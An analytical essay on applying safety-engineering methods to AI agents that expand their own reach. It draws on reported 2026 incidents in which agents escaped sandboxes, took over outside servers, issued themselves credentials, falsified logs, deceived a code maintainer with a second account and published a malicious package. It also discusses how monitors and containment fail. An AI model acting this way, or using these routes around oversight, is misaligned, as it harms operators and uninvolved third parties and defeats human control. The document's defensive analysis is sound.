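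The operator also has no authority over these people. AISI could not require a volunteer on GitHub to check code more carefully. By Leveson's test of control, the volunteer belongs in the environment, even though a control structure describes the volunteer's behaviour much better. An analyst can reasonably treat the volunteer both ways, using the worst-case condition to decide how much contact to allow and the control structure to plan how to detect failures.

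### Insiders, contractors and confidence tricksters

A security specialist might object that none of this is new, since companies have dealt with dishonest employees, careless contractors and fraudulent phone calls for decades. They limit what each person can do alone, require a second approval for risky changes, verify who is making a request, and train staff to report anything odd. STPA diagrams also routinely include people, some of whom make bad decisions.

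Much of ordinary security practice carries over to agents. Code review stopped the attack on myNetwork, and Demir took the standard precaution of opening suspicious code in a sandbox. The rule that staff need the operator's approval before acting on the coding agent's requests resembles what a sensible company would tell them about unknown callers. AISI likewise recommends standard security practice as the most effective response, though it adds that in several cases this succeeded only narrowly and depended on human vigilance.

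The comparison with employees and contractors is weaker than the comparison with fraud. A company knows who its employees and contractors are, so it can train them and limit their access in advance, but a freelancer hired by an agent is unknown to the company. Confidence tricksters, like agents, choose the people they involve, but a company's defences against them protect the company. If the company's own agent deceives a stranger, the company's staff training does not protect that stranger.

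An agent may also choose a victim for reasons that no analyst would anticipate. A list of likely targets for AISI's agents might have included cloud providers and the makers of the test software, but almost certainly not myNetwork, which had no connection to the test. The agent chose it only because of a coincidence between two domain names.

A second approval can be a weaker safeguard outside the company. It works only if the two approvers are different people, which a company can check against its staff records. Two accounts insisted to the maintainer of myNetwork that the code was safe, but the maintainer had no such records to check whether they belonged to different people.

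## Safety methods for systems whose members change

Safety engineers have long worked on systems that new members can join. An air traffic control centre handles aircraft that its designers never inspected, and a farmer can attach one company's baler to another company's tractor. Safety methods can therefore work when a system's members change, but engineers mostly designed them for changes that operators make themselves or can at least see. An AI agent may change the system's members itself without telling anyone.

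### Drift and management of change

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson assumes that every system keeps adapting, especially one with people in it, so its control structure has to stay effective long after the analyst drew it. In one of her examples, controllers aboard AWACS radar aircraft directed traffic in a no-fly zone. Over time, they stopped handing off helicopters that entered or left the zone and stopped using the coded destinations that helicopter pilots were still giving them. Safety depended on the controllers knowing where every aircraft was, and nobody noticed that they no longer did until a friendly-fire accident.

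Most industries have "management of change" procedures, which require someone to evaluate how a planned change would affect safety before it goes ahead. The Flixborough chemical plant exploded after its staff replaced a reactor with a temporary pipe without a proper hazard analysis. Leveson infers from the number of similar accidents that many companies have such procedures but don't enforce them.

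Management of change suits an operator who wants to connect an agent to a new database. It can also cover an agent that asks for more machines, if the company requires approval before providing them. It does not cover an agent that finds a password and logs in to a machine without asking.

For unplanned changes, Leveson recommends taking baseline requirements from the hazard analysis, making someone responsible for each, and responding quickly to violations, because people lower their estimate of a risk after a period without accidents. The FRAM study of an AI developer described a similar loosening of controls. Leveson also opposes waiving requirements that prove inconvenient. Such exceptions can easily become permanent. When NASA lost the space shuttle *Columbia*, it was regularly waiving more than 3,000 potentially critical failure modes, and more than a third of those waivers had gone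 ten years without review. The US Navy's submarine safety programme has granted one waiver in more than 45 years, for a submarine that sank with its crew less than a year later. This one case doesn't prove that the waiver caused the sinking.

OpenAI's staff did something similar on 27 June 2026. They saw agents using the package service to get into other parts of the network and advised that the run could continue. A rule against waivers would have required them to stop the run or redesign the test.

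Drift usually takes months or years, so occasional audits have a reasonable chance of catching it. But at Hugging Face, agents went from their first command on a production server to administrator-level access in less than 13 hours. If breaches begin at random times, a daily audit would find them an average of 12 hours after they begin. Leveson also warns that people may tidy up for an audit and go back to normal afterwards. Operators have the same problem with agents, because some AI models can recognise a test.

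### Leading indicators tied to assumptions

Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, proposes a more systematic way to catch unplanned changes. A leading indicator is a warning sign that an assumption behind the safety analysis has failed or is becoming weak. Collecting more data isn't enough, since NASA was gathering 600 shuttle metrics a month before the *Columbia* accident and none of them helped to predict it. Each indicator should therefore state:

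- the assumption it tests
- how someone will check it
- when they will check it
- what they will do if the assumption is false

Leveson wants people to decide on the action in advance because they tend to explain away bad news when it arrives. In 1982, an audit of the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal noted most of the practices that led directly to the 1984 gas leak there, one of the worst industrial accidents in history. The company never made sure that anyone corrected them.

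She chooses which assumptions to monitor by whether they could plausibly fail during the system's life, not by how likely they are to fail. Engineers had estimated that one kind of take-off damage to the DC-10 airliner would happen less than once in a billion flights, but it happened four times in the aircraft's first few years. Judging by plausibility alone suits AI agents because nobody has good figures for how often an agent will try something new.

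Here are two indicators for the coding agent from the sandbox example. The times are illustrative.

| | Shared-service indicator | Stop-command indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | The agent takes packages from the package service but puts nothing there | The stop command ends everything through which the agent can act |
| How to check | Compare the service's files and accounts with a list that only its maintainers can edit | Stop a test run, then look for programs, accounts and messages that remain |
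| When | Every ten minutes | Weekly, and after any change to a shared service |
| Action if false | Stop the agent and remove its access to the service | Start no new runs until staff have removed the leftovers and fixed the command |

Similar indicators would probably have helped OpenAI. An agent wrote a file to the package service on 20 April, five weeks before agents first reached the internet. The second indicator might have revealed the extra administrator accounts before later agents used what earlier ones had left behind.

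The shared-service indicator gives a warning while the agent is still inside B, the reach the analyst assumed. This matters because, as Leveson notes, checking an assumption after the hazard has occurred is probably too late to prevent a loss. An indicator that looked for copies of the agent on strangers' servers would be much less useful, even if someone could build it.

There is some evidence that analysts can find indicators that experienced staff have missed. Leveson reports that when researchers applied an extension of STPA to a drinking-water plant, they identified 43 warning signs, 37 of which the plant was not using. Its managers and staff added 14 to their safety system. Unlike water, however, an AI agent might look for a way around the sensors. Each indicator also covers only an assumption that someone thought to write down, so an analyst who had never considered the ticket queue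 as a route for recruitment would not have an indicator for it.

The designers of TCAS, the collision-warning system on most airliners, assumed that every aircraft carries a working transponder, a radio that reports its position to others. TCAS neither displays nor warns about an aircraft that enters the area without one. Aviation authorities can require transponders in their airspace and check that aircraft carry them, but the operator of an AI agent has no comparable authority over the machines the agent might take over.

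### Conditional certificates for machines that connect in the field

A baler, which gathers cut hay into bales, can control a modern tractor's speed, steering and hydraulics. If there were 20 tractor models and 50 attachments, manufacturers would have to analyze 1,000 pairs, and each new tractor model would add 50 more.

A conditional safety certificate avoids this by describing each machine separately. It lists guarantees, which are safety properties the machine will provide, and demands, which are properties it needs from whatever it connects to (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2021, *WAP: Digital Dependability Identities*). The manufacturers in this example would then need 70 analyses, one for each machine, instead of 1,000, one for each pair.

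In a simplified version with invented requirements, the process works like this:

1. The baler's manufacturer looks for ways the combination could become dangerous. The baling scenario in EMC2's *WP6*, from a European research project, includes hydraulic flow starting when nobody wants it, for example because a sensor or a control unit has failed.
2. The manufacturer writes the baler's certificate. It guarantees safe automatic baling, but demands that the tractor keep to the commanded speed and shut off the hydraulics when told to.
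3. Safety experts or an independent body check the argument and the evidence behind the certificate before issuing it.
4. The tractor's manufacturer does the same for the tractor, without needing to know about this particular baler.
5. When the farmer connects the two machines, software compares the baler's demands with the tractor's guarantees. It also collects "runtime evidence", which can be any test with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the driver is in the seat.
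6. If every condition holds, automatic baling can start.

The last two steps amount to evaluating a logical formula:

automatic baling allowed = speed guarantee AND hydraulic guarantee AND driver present

A certificate can include several versions of a guarantee, each with its own conditions. If the tractor can't guarantee the hydraulic shut-off, the software might still allow the baler to display advice while the farmer drives. The method therefore determines both whether the tractor and baler may run together and how much they may do.

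This answers part of the objection to a fixed boundary, because the combination of tractor and baler gets a safety check even though the tractor's manufacturer did not include this baler in its analysis. Schneider and colleagues describe the certificates as an early implementation that is not yet mature enough, so the main evidence for them is their design rather than a record of prevented accidents.

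#### An outside relay with no certificate

Suppose the coding agent's certificate requires that its operator be able to stop any machine that carries out the agent's commands. The agent then connects to a relay on a stranger's server, as OpenAI's agents did at the cloud company Modal. The relay has no certificate, so there is no guarantee that the operator can stop it. The requirement is not met, and the software rejects the combination. The analyst does not have to predict which relay the agent will choose, or even that it will use one.

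But the refusal depends on detecting the connection. A tractor and a baler both run the checking software, which starts when they are plugged together. When an agent sends an ordinary web request, the relay does not trigger a check, so the operator has to put one somewhere the agent's traffic must pass, such as the sandbox's network filter.

A check there could still miss the relay. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through the package service, an approved member of the system. Software that compared only the agent's certificate with the package service's might have found a perfect match. Catching the relay would also have required the service to report every machine it connected to, but the agents had administrator rights over an earlier copy of that service.

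Credentials cause a similar problem. A certificate issued by a trusted body may be hard to forge, but an agent with a stolen password can send its commands through a machine that has a genuine one. The software would then verify the machine without detecting that an unauthorized party was using it.

### Dynamic safety cases

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers traditionally finish it before the system enters service. According to *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023), the reasoning is that if the argument needs changing after operation begins, it was invalid from the start. That view is sensible for a bridge, but it gives the operator of a changing system a reason not to look for problems.

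In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, Denney, Pai and Habli (2015) proposed updating the safety case throughout a system's life and gave an example from aviation. According to *Design-time Specification of DMSC in Support of Run-Time Safety Assessment*, the aim is to recheck design assumptions while the system is running. Engineers can do this by linking claims in the safety case's argument to safety performance indicators, which are measured during operation.

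For OpenAI's test, part of a safety case might have gone like this:

- **Conclusion:** An agent in the test can't harm anyone outside OpenAI.
- **Supporting claim:** The agent can't reach the internet.
- **Assumption behind that claim:** The agent can use the package service only to fetch packages.
- **Indicator:** The number of other actions that agents take on the service.

The alarm of 27 June would have contradicted the assumption, leaving the conclusion without support. Staff would then have had to repair the argument or stop relying on it. That might have made the alarm harder to dismiss as a minor oddity in one test, although staff could still have failed to act on it.

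#### Updating confidence with numbers

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) feeds such indicators into a numerical safety argument. Subjective logic divides confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. In one common rule, if r checks support the claim and s checks contradict it,

belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2)

After 98 checks that all support the claim, belief is 98 ÷ 100 = 0.98, and the remaining 0.02 is uncertainty. If one of the 98 had contradicted the claim, belief would still be 0.97.

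That small drop is reasonable for a claim such as "the sensor is usually accurate", but badly misleading for "the agent can't leave its sandbox", which one confirmed exit disproves. An undetected exit is worse, because every check that misses it counts as a clean result and raises confidence in the claim while the agent is outside. A developer using such a method would need to treat some claims as all-or-nothing and separately estimate how often the checks miss an exit.

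#### Safety cases for frontier AI

Researchers have also begun adapting dynamic safety cases to the most capable AI models. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) develops reusable templates for safety cases and lists several obstacles to keeping them current at the scale of these models. Operators may collect more live evidence than they can process, safety cases are hard to revise automatically when an AI's behaviour changes, and no agreed standards exist for managing the evidence.

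Investigators of the Hugging Face attack had so much evidence that they had to rely on AI agents to read the transcripts. A dynamic safety case would need similar help every day, from models that might make mistakes or have reason to hide something.

### Runtime checks built for AI agents

Several groups have recently proposed runtime assurance for AI agents, which means checking safety arguments and their assumptions during operation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes it among its principles because an agent that retains information over long periods may stop behaving as it did when it was approved. The document recommends memory checkpoints for returning to an earlier state, and cloud platforms that isolate each session and clear it at the end. Clearing sessions would limit what an agent could leave for its successors, but only in places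 the platform counts as part of the session, and OpenAI's agents left their material in a shared service.

*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) addresses approvals that go out of date before an agent acts on them. For example, a manager might approve a payment in the morning, the supplier's bank details might change at noon, and the agent might pay the old account that afternoon. The paper describes software that records the facts an approval depends on, cancels the approval if a logged change affects those facts, and checks again immediately before the agent acts.

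The researchers replayed 42 scripted cases. The software identified 15 approvals that had become invalid, held back 14 of the associated actions, and took corrective steps for the other, which had already had an effect. The comparison system was designed never to re-examine an approval, so it could not have caught any of the 15. The result shows that the software works as intended on prepared examples, but not that it would do better than a sensible alternative. Two of the four authors give email addresses at runctrl.ai, so an independent test would be more persuasive.

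These results are also of limited use for understanding boundary expansion, because the software responds only to changes in a log. If an agent opens an account with an outside provider and nobody logs it, every approval remains valid.

*Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) comes closer to the tractor's connection check. For each action an agent proposes, its rules return "allow", "require review" or "deny". They also check whether a given component may carry out a given task, and repeat the check before each execution and after any switch to another component. A newly attached tool would therefore have to pass this check before the agent could use it. The paper specifies a policy that has not yet been implemented in working software, so there is no evidence yet of how often the rules would wrongly block or allow an action or component.

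Both approaches need reliable information about what the agent is doing. The monitor in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) adds each observed event to a record and tests the record against a list of safety properties. If it finds a violation, it pauses the agent, reverses its actions or alerts a person. The record is append-only and tamper-evident, which according to the paper gives the monitor a complete and trustworthy account of the agent's behaviour. But protecting a record from later changes doesn't guarantee that it was true or complete to begin with. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified their own recorded output. The record may also omit what an agent does through a stranger's server.

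According to *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of methods for validating agents, most monitoring papers describe local safeguards but do not connect them to the system's requirements, its simulations and the evidence an auditor would need. An alarm is more useful if the person who receives it knows which safety claim it undermines. OpenAI's responders had an alarm in June but, as far as the company's account shows, nothing that linked it to a safety claim.

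### Three conditions the methods share

These methods work best when new members announce themselves or can at least be detected, when they belong to types that someone has already analyzed, and when neither the agent nor the new members work against the check.

A baler meets all three conditions because it has a plug, its manufacturer follows an industry standard, and it has no motive to misrepresent what it is. The forms of boundary expansion violate these conditions in different ways.

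| Form of expansion | Announced or detectable | Known type | Not working against the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-exfiltration | Breaks once the copy runs elsewhere, because the operator receives no reports from it | Partly holds; the operator knows the model but not the machine or its owner | Breaks if the agent conceals the transfer |
| Resource acquisition | Holds on the company's own accounts; often breaks with stolen credentials or new accounts | Usually holds for rented machines; breaks for a stranger's application | Can hold if the agent only wants to finish its task |
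| Recruitment | Breaks if the agent uses a channel nobody monitors | Breaks for strangers and outside agents, whose behaviour nobody has certified | Breaks if a recruit helps to deceive the people doing the checking |

Resource acquisition is the easiest to handle. The chat service that grew to 64 replicas met all three conditions, because each replica was an ordinary copy on the company's own cluster. An indicator for the total number of replicas would have been enough.

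Recruitment is the greatest problem for certificates, because a person can't publish reliable guarantees about how they will respond to an agent. A company can train and test its staff, so that they become something like a known type, but it can't do this for the maintainer of an open-source project. In the myNetwork case, the agent also broke the condition about not working against the check when it created a second account to vouch for its code.

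Self-exfiltration mainly makes a model harder to detect. Before the transfer, the operator can inspect the machines that hold the model and monitor them for unusual access to the weights. Afterwards, the operator may have to rely on a third party to notice the copy.

### Detection with a safe fallback

A defender of these methods can reply that nobody needs to predict the new member. A tractor can block any attachment without a valid certificate from taking control, and the farmer can go on driving by hand. Similarly, an operator could stop an agent whenever it connected to something unapproved and investigate later. Detection and a safe fallback would then be sufficient, even though the analyst's diagram omits the new member.

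This is a strong reply, and it would have worked for much of the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI could have ended without knowing anything about Modal or Hugging Face. OpenAI had a fallback but lacked timely detection and, in June, a decision to act.

But a fallback exists only if the operator can still carry it out, so the parts of the agent's reach that could cause a loss must lie inside C(t). Stopping the model is enough unless a copy of it, or something else the agent left behind, keeps working elsewhere.

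Stopping also has to be safe. For an agent that manages capacity for emergency calls, the fallback might be a fixed number of machines and a person on duty, which the company has to arrange in advance.

Finally, the fallback has to come in time:

detection time + decision time + stopping time < time until the loss

Under OpenAI's August rules, issuing an alert, checking it and stopping the agent can take about an hour after detection, far less than the nearly 13 hours that the agents at Hugging Face needed. An hour would still have been too slow for the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published during Anthropic's tests, because the package reached 15 real systems in about that time. Stopping the model would also have left the package in the public registry, so the fallback would have needed someone at the registry who could remove it.

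For self-exfiltration, the deadline is the moment a working copy starts running outside the operator's control. A developer that relies on detection would have to show that it could notice and stop the transfer before then, even if the model chose a time when few staff were at work.

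## Containment proposals that try to hold the boundary in place

Containment tries to prevent an agent from crossing its boundary, whereas a fallback deals with an agent that already has. If containment keeps the agent's reach A(t) inside B, the boundary the analyst assumed, the diagram drawn before deployment stays accurate and the objection to a fixed boundary is much weaker.

Early proposals for "AI boxing", which predate language models, would have kept an advanced AI on a computer with no network connection and let it exchange only text with a human gatekeeper. In 2002, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played the part of the AI in two such conversations, and both gatekeepers agreed to let him out. These were games between people, so they are weak evidence about machines, but they suggested that containment depends on the gatekeeper as well as on the computer's isolation. Current proposals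 deal mostly with networks, credentials and monitoring, because a developer may run tens of thousands of agents at once.

### OpenAI's plan of August 2026

The plan OpenAI published with its account of the Hugging Face intrusion assumes that agents will sometimes defeat a control, perhaps through a flaw nobody knew about. It is meant to keep agents contained even after they defeat one control.

Under the plan, high-risk training and testing jobs run inside virtual machines, which behave like separate computers and keep the agent's code away from the host. Two layers of network control limit what each job can reach, one for the sandbox and one for the cluster of machines around it, so an agent that took over its sandbox would still be restricted by the cluster's controls.

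The plan bars high-risk jobs from reaching the internet directly or through indirect routes such as the package service, which OpenAI has removed from these research containers. These jobs can use only a service that supplies stored web content. The relay that agents set up on Hugging Face in May went through this service, which at the time let some jobs reach live sites. Lower-risk jobs may still fetch live pages if OpenAI approves each case.

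The plan also stops jobs from changing their own network boundary. On 19 July, agents that had gained control of part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure created public entry points, which could have exposed some internal machines to traffic from the internet. These agents could rewrite network rules that an analyst would normally treat as fixed.

The table matches each measure to the forms of boundary expansion it mainly addresses.

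| Measure | Form of expansion | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent network layers | Self-exfiltration; acquisition of outside machines and accounts | Anything that both layers allow through |
| No direct or indirect internet for high-risk jobs | Acquisition of outside resources; recruitment of outside people and services | The stored-web service, and exceptions for other jobs |
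| Jobs cannot change their own network boundary | Acquisition of new routes and the machines they lead to | Rules that staff have set wrongly |
| Supporting services isolated, restricted or replaced | Recruitment of other agents through shared storage | Services that the work can't do without |
| Shutdown by type of job, agent or task | Every form, while the agent runs on OpenAI's machines | Copies elsewhere, and accounts or files left behind |
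| Wider monitoring with a 30-minute response rule | Every form, if the monitor recognises it in time | Activity the monitor misses or misreads |

Under the response rule, the responders who let the run continue on 27 June would have been expected to pause it unless they could show that the alert was false. OpenAI is also working on a system that ends an evaluation if the people it pages don't respond.

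OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. This is the company's own estimate, made after it knew what the attack looked like. The estimate's value also depends on how often the same monitor would have raised false alarms.

The estimate concerns the breach, when the agents first got Hugging Face's servers to disclose information. They had reached the internet about three days earlier, so an alarm a day before the breach could still have come two days after they left their sandbox. That alarm would have given OpenAI time to prevent most of the harm, but it wouldn't have kept the original analysis valid.

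### Anthropic's measures of 31 August

Anthropic needed different fixes because its agents hadn't had to break out of anything. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. When that configuration was wrong, nothing else kept the agents off the internet.

Anthropic paused external cyber tests of its unreleased models and, briefly, internal ones too. Before restarting them, it built a classifier that looks for unexpected internet access and attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks that action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is faster than a 30-minute response rule, and the extra speed would matter in a case like the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published. It also makes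 false alarms more disruptive, since each one ends a run.

Anthropic also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. A classifier is harder to use in these environments because a model that loses reward whenever the classifier flags it may learn to avoid detection instead of learning to stay within its boundary. Anthropic says it modified the training version of the classifier to avoid creating this incentive.

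Much of Anthropic's other hardening began in April, before anyone had noticed the incidents. The company blocked all outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default and reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. These steps mainly make self-exfiltration harder. It also retired some shared internal services, which agents could otherwise use to find each other. By its own account, this work missed evaluations, above all those that outside companies ran, where Anthropic's agents were working on machines that weren't its own.

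It has therefore asked organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt several practices:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation.
- The model first tries to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.
- The tester confirms that each challenge has a solution.
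- The prompt gives boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as claims ("You do not have internet access").
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the run if the model leaves its permitted scope.

The change of wording in the prompt helps because an instruction still applies when the analyst has got B wrong, whereas a false claim about the network made it easier for Anthropic's agents to treat the real internet as part of the simulation. Agents don't always obey instructions, as the experiments with computing quotas showed, so the new wording can only be one of several safeguards.

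Checking that a challenge has a solution gives the agent less reason to leave. Anthropic tested a related idea by training a model on 80 real environments where it could cheat. In simulations, the trained model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack internal and outside systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. Because Anthropic chose these environments for their flaws, the result shows that such training can lead to this behavior, but not how much it contributed to the real incidents.

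### Caps on outgoing data

An egress cap limits how fast data can leave a protected environment. It works against self-exfiltration because a model's weights are large. The time a transfer takes is

time = size ÷ rate

If the weights total one terabyte, transferring them takes about 11.6 days at 1 megabyte per second and about 2.8 hours at 100 megabytes per second.

The cap only delays the transfer, so someone has to notice and stop it before it finishes. A developer can use this to choose the cap:

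rate < size ÷ (time to notice and stop the transfer)

If detection takes one hour, a cap of just under 278 megabytes per second is low enough to prevent the transfer of a full terabyte in that time. If it takes ten days, the typical detection time that Palisade cited for ordinary intrusions, the cap has to be below about 1.2 megabytes per second. A developer with poor monitoring therefore has to accept a much slower network.

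A cap on upload speed delays smaller models less. The 119 gigabytes that some of Palisade's agents had to move would take about 33 hours at 1 megabyte per second and 20 minutes at 100. Like a computing quota, the cap also has to apply to the total across all machines. Ten machines, each limited to 1 megabyte per second, can together send a terabyte in about 28 hours.

OpenAI's August plan includes "volumetric detection" on approved connections, which checks how much data passes through them. This is similar to a cap but weaker, because detecting a large transfer doesn't slow it down.

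Bandwidth caps do very little against credential theft or recruitment, because neither needs much data. At 1 megabyte per second, a 20-character password takes about 0.00002 seconds to send. Even the 16-megabyte private archive that agents copied from Hugging Face in July would have taken only 16 seconds. An email asking a developer for login details might be one kilobyte long. To delay it by an hour, the company would need a cap of about 0.3 bytes per second, which is practically the same as disconnecting the network.

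Tripwires are better suited to small thefts, and OpenAI is adding some that rely on deception. For example, a company might leave a fake password where only an agent exploring beyond its task would find it, and raise an alarm when anyone tries to use it. The alarm doesn't depend on how much data the agent takes. But the tripwire would not detect an agent that asked a person for help.

### The DNS incident of 20 September

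By September, OpenAI had removed live internet access from the training of its most capable models and given them a stored version of the web, which it calls an "offline world". On 20 September, a model escaped it by exploiting a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones, according to a company statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). The model then queried an outside company's chatbot.

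Getting a chatbot to answer a question is a mild form of recruitment, and OpenAI reported that it had contained the incident. The incident is important because it happened less than four weeks after OpenAI published its plan for independent layers. An ordinary mistake in a supporting service made it possible, which shows how easily the configuration of a real network can differ from the design on paper. The incident doesn't show that the complete design fails, because OpenAI may not have finished putting the plan into effect.

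OpenAI then suspended tool use by its most capable models, as CircleID's *OpenAI Agent Bypasses Internet Restrictions Through DNS* reports. OpenAI resumed training these models on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

During the pause, on 28 September, OpenAI set out what it wanted developers to do before continuing such training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation for any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misbehaviour. OpenAI would ideally like the documentation to amount to a full safety case, but calls this an "aspirational north star". It doubts that safety cases for AI can yet match those for aviation or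 nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that developers did not plan for.

A safety case concerns deployment in a given context, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). OpenAI's proposal applies the argument before deployment, which makes sense because OpenAI's agents attacked other companies during testing. The context is the difficult part, because a safety case for a sandboxed agent covers the sandbox and so needs good evidence that the agent will stay there.

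### Testing the offline world

OpenAI tried to gather that evidence by having teams of agents, powered by its most cyber-capable models, look for weaknesses in its research environments. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, reports that the agents found ways to escape virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

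OpenAI kept some outside connections in the offline environment for metrics, logging and authentication, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The article also reports that the testing agents found flaws in almost all of these connections, and that the flaws gave them limited internet access. OpenAI says it has since patched software and tightened the network restrictions.

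Logging is hard to remove because the operator needs a record of what the agent does, and that record has to leave the agent's environment. The logging connection helps keep the agent inside C(t), but it may also give the agent a way out of B. Engineers can make the connection narrow and let data flow only outwards, but the agent might still be able to influence that data.

OpenAI concluded that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity". Routes that are hard to use could still exist, as could easy ones that the monitors would detect. OpenAI is therefore relying on monitoring as well as isolation.

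A pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems gives some reason for caution about monitors. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported that the review, conducted earlier in the year, had found several new weaknesses. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The monitors around the training environment may not have had this weakness. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

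### Measures for after an escape

If containment fails, somebody has to take back what the agent gained. Carlucci and colleagues' clean-up constraint for an AI developer covers credentials and accounts inside the company. But revoking credentials fails if the agent can issue itself replacements, as OpenAI's agents did on 19 July, so the company also has to remove the means of creating them.

The developer also has to account for its own copies of the model. By 23 July, OpenAI had reportedly shut down every job using the family of research models involved in the attack and locked down the weights. On 29 July, it shut down another version it had missed. It then had to isolate the remaining copies in restricted storage and begin changing the keys that protect them. If a developer can overlook a version of a model on its own machines for six days, it would probably have much more trouble finding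 a copy on machines it doesn't control.

#### Cloud providers

OpenAI's plan assigns duties mostly to OpenAI, and Anthropic's practices apply to partners who agree to them. Neither gives the developer authority over a cloud company whose customer's machine has become a relay, because only a contract or a law could do that.

The July attack suggests that such a duty might not reasonably extend to detecting every runaway agent. That would have been very hard for Modal, the cloud company whose customer's application the agents took over. Modal told OpenAI that its own platform and isolation had held. The application didn't require a login, so Modal might have had little reason to suspect anything.

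Requiring providers to suspend a machine quickly after a verified request, as considered for the sandbox example, seems more practical. The rules would have to specify who can make a request and what proof they need, because otherwise an attacker could use a request to take a competitor offline. The requirement also wouldn't help until the developer knew that its agent had escaped and which provider to call, and OpenAI knew neither in July.

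#### Sharing and investigating incidents

METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 had already documented 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

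METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. That would be too late to stop an agent that has already escaped, but the investigation could help developers find out whether their own boundaries have the same weakness.

Anthropic's experience supports this. It began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and found an incident that had gone unnoticed since April. In a letter published by Rep. Casar's office, members of Congress object that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. They are critics of the company, but the dates come from Anthropic's own account and make the objection hard to dismiss.

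Disclosure can also help people who have nothing to do with AI development. OpenAI's testing agents found a security flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. The source code had contained a fix since February, but nobody had known the bug was a security problem, and no new version had been released. The maintainers released updated versions after OpenAI told them. OpenAI has also informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, which at least gives them a chance to change their passwords.

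### Useful agents need openings

The simplest way to contain an agent is to disconnect it, but this makes most agents much less useful. The coding agent in the sandbox example needs software libraries, and somebody has to receive its repairs. The company could put copies of common libraries inside the sandbox and have staff add others on request. That would remove the connection to the package service, but the agent would have to wait whenever it needed a library that staff hadn't anticipated.

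OpenAI's offline world works on the same principle. In it, a model can learn to browse and use applications without accessing a real website. OpenAI says that live access isn't necessary for training or most evaluations, and plans to keep it off until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". It hasn't said what those safeguards would be, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Anthropic has also begun restricting internet access for its newest models, according to The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access*.

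Full physical separation would be more expensive. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, says it would require stationing research teams at data centres around the world, and doubts the extra security would be worth it. Even without separation, the measures take a lot of money, computing power and staff time. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, and said that securing its research environments had caused great cost and delay. Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

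These drawbacks are easier to accept in training than in ordinary use. Customers buy agents that can send real emails and edit files on their own computers, and a stored copy of the web doesn't help with either. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) accordingly describes different protections for different stages. The company relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring during training, then more on the model's own alignment and on controls built into the product as the model gains wider access.

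An analyst can therefore draw quite a tight boundary around a model in training, but has to loosen it when the company starts selling the model. A customer might connect the agent to a calendar, a payment account and three outside services on the first afternoon. Containment can still limit some of what the agent does, for example by blocking unapproved payments, but it can no longer rely on the agent having no outside connections.

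### Proving that the boundary holds

Containment keeps the assumption of a fixed boundary and makes the developer responsible for proving that it holds. The analyst has to show that the agent can't escape, rather than predict what it might do if it did. This is an improvement because showing that the agent can't escape mostly involves machines that the developer owns and can inspect.

The claim is still hard to prove, since a single way out refutes it. Suppose agents make 3,000 independent attempts to escape and all of them fail. A standard approximation then puts the chance of success per attempt below

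3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%

with 95% confidence. That sounds good for one agent. If the company runs 20,000 agents and each has a 0.1% chance, it should expect 20 escapes. To bring the upper limit on the expected number of escapes down to 0.01, it would need

3 × 20,000 ÷ 0.01 = 6,000,000

failed attempts without a single success.

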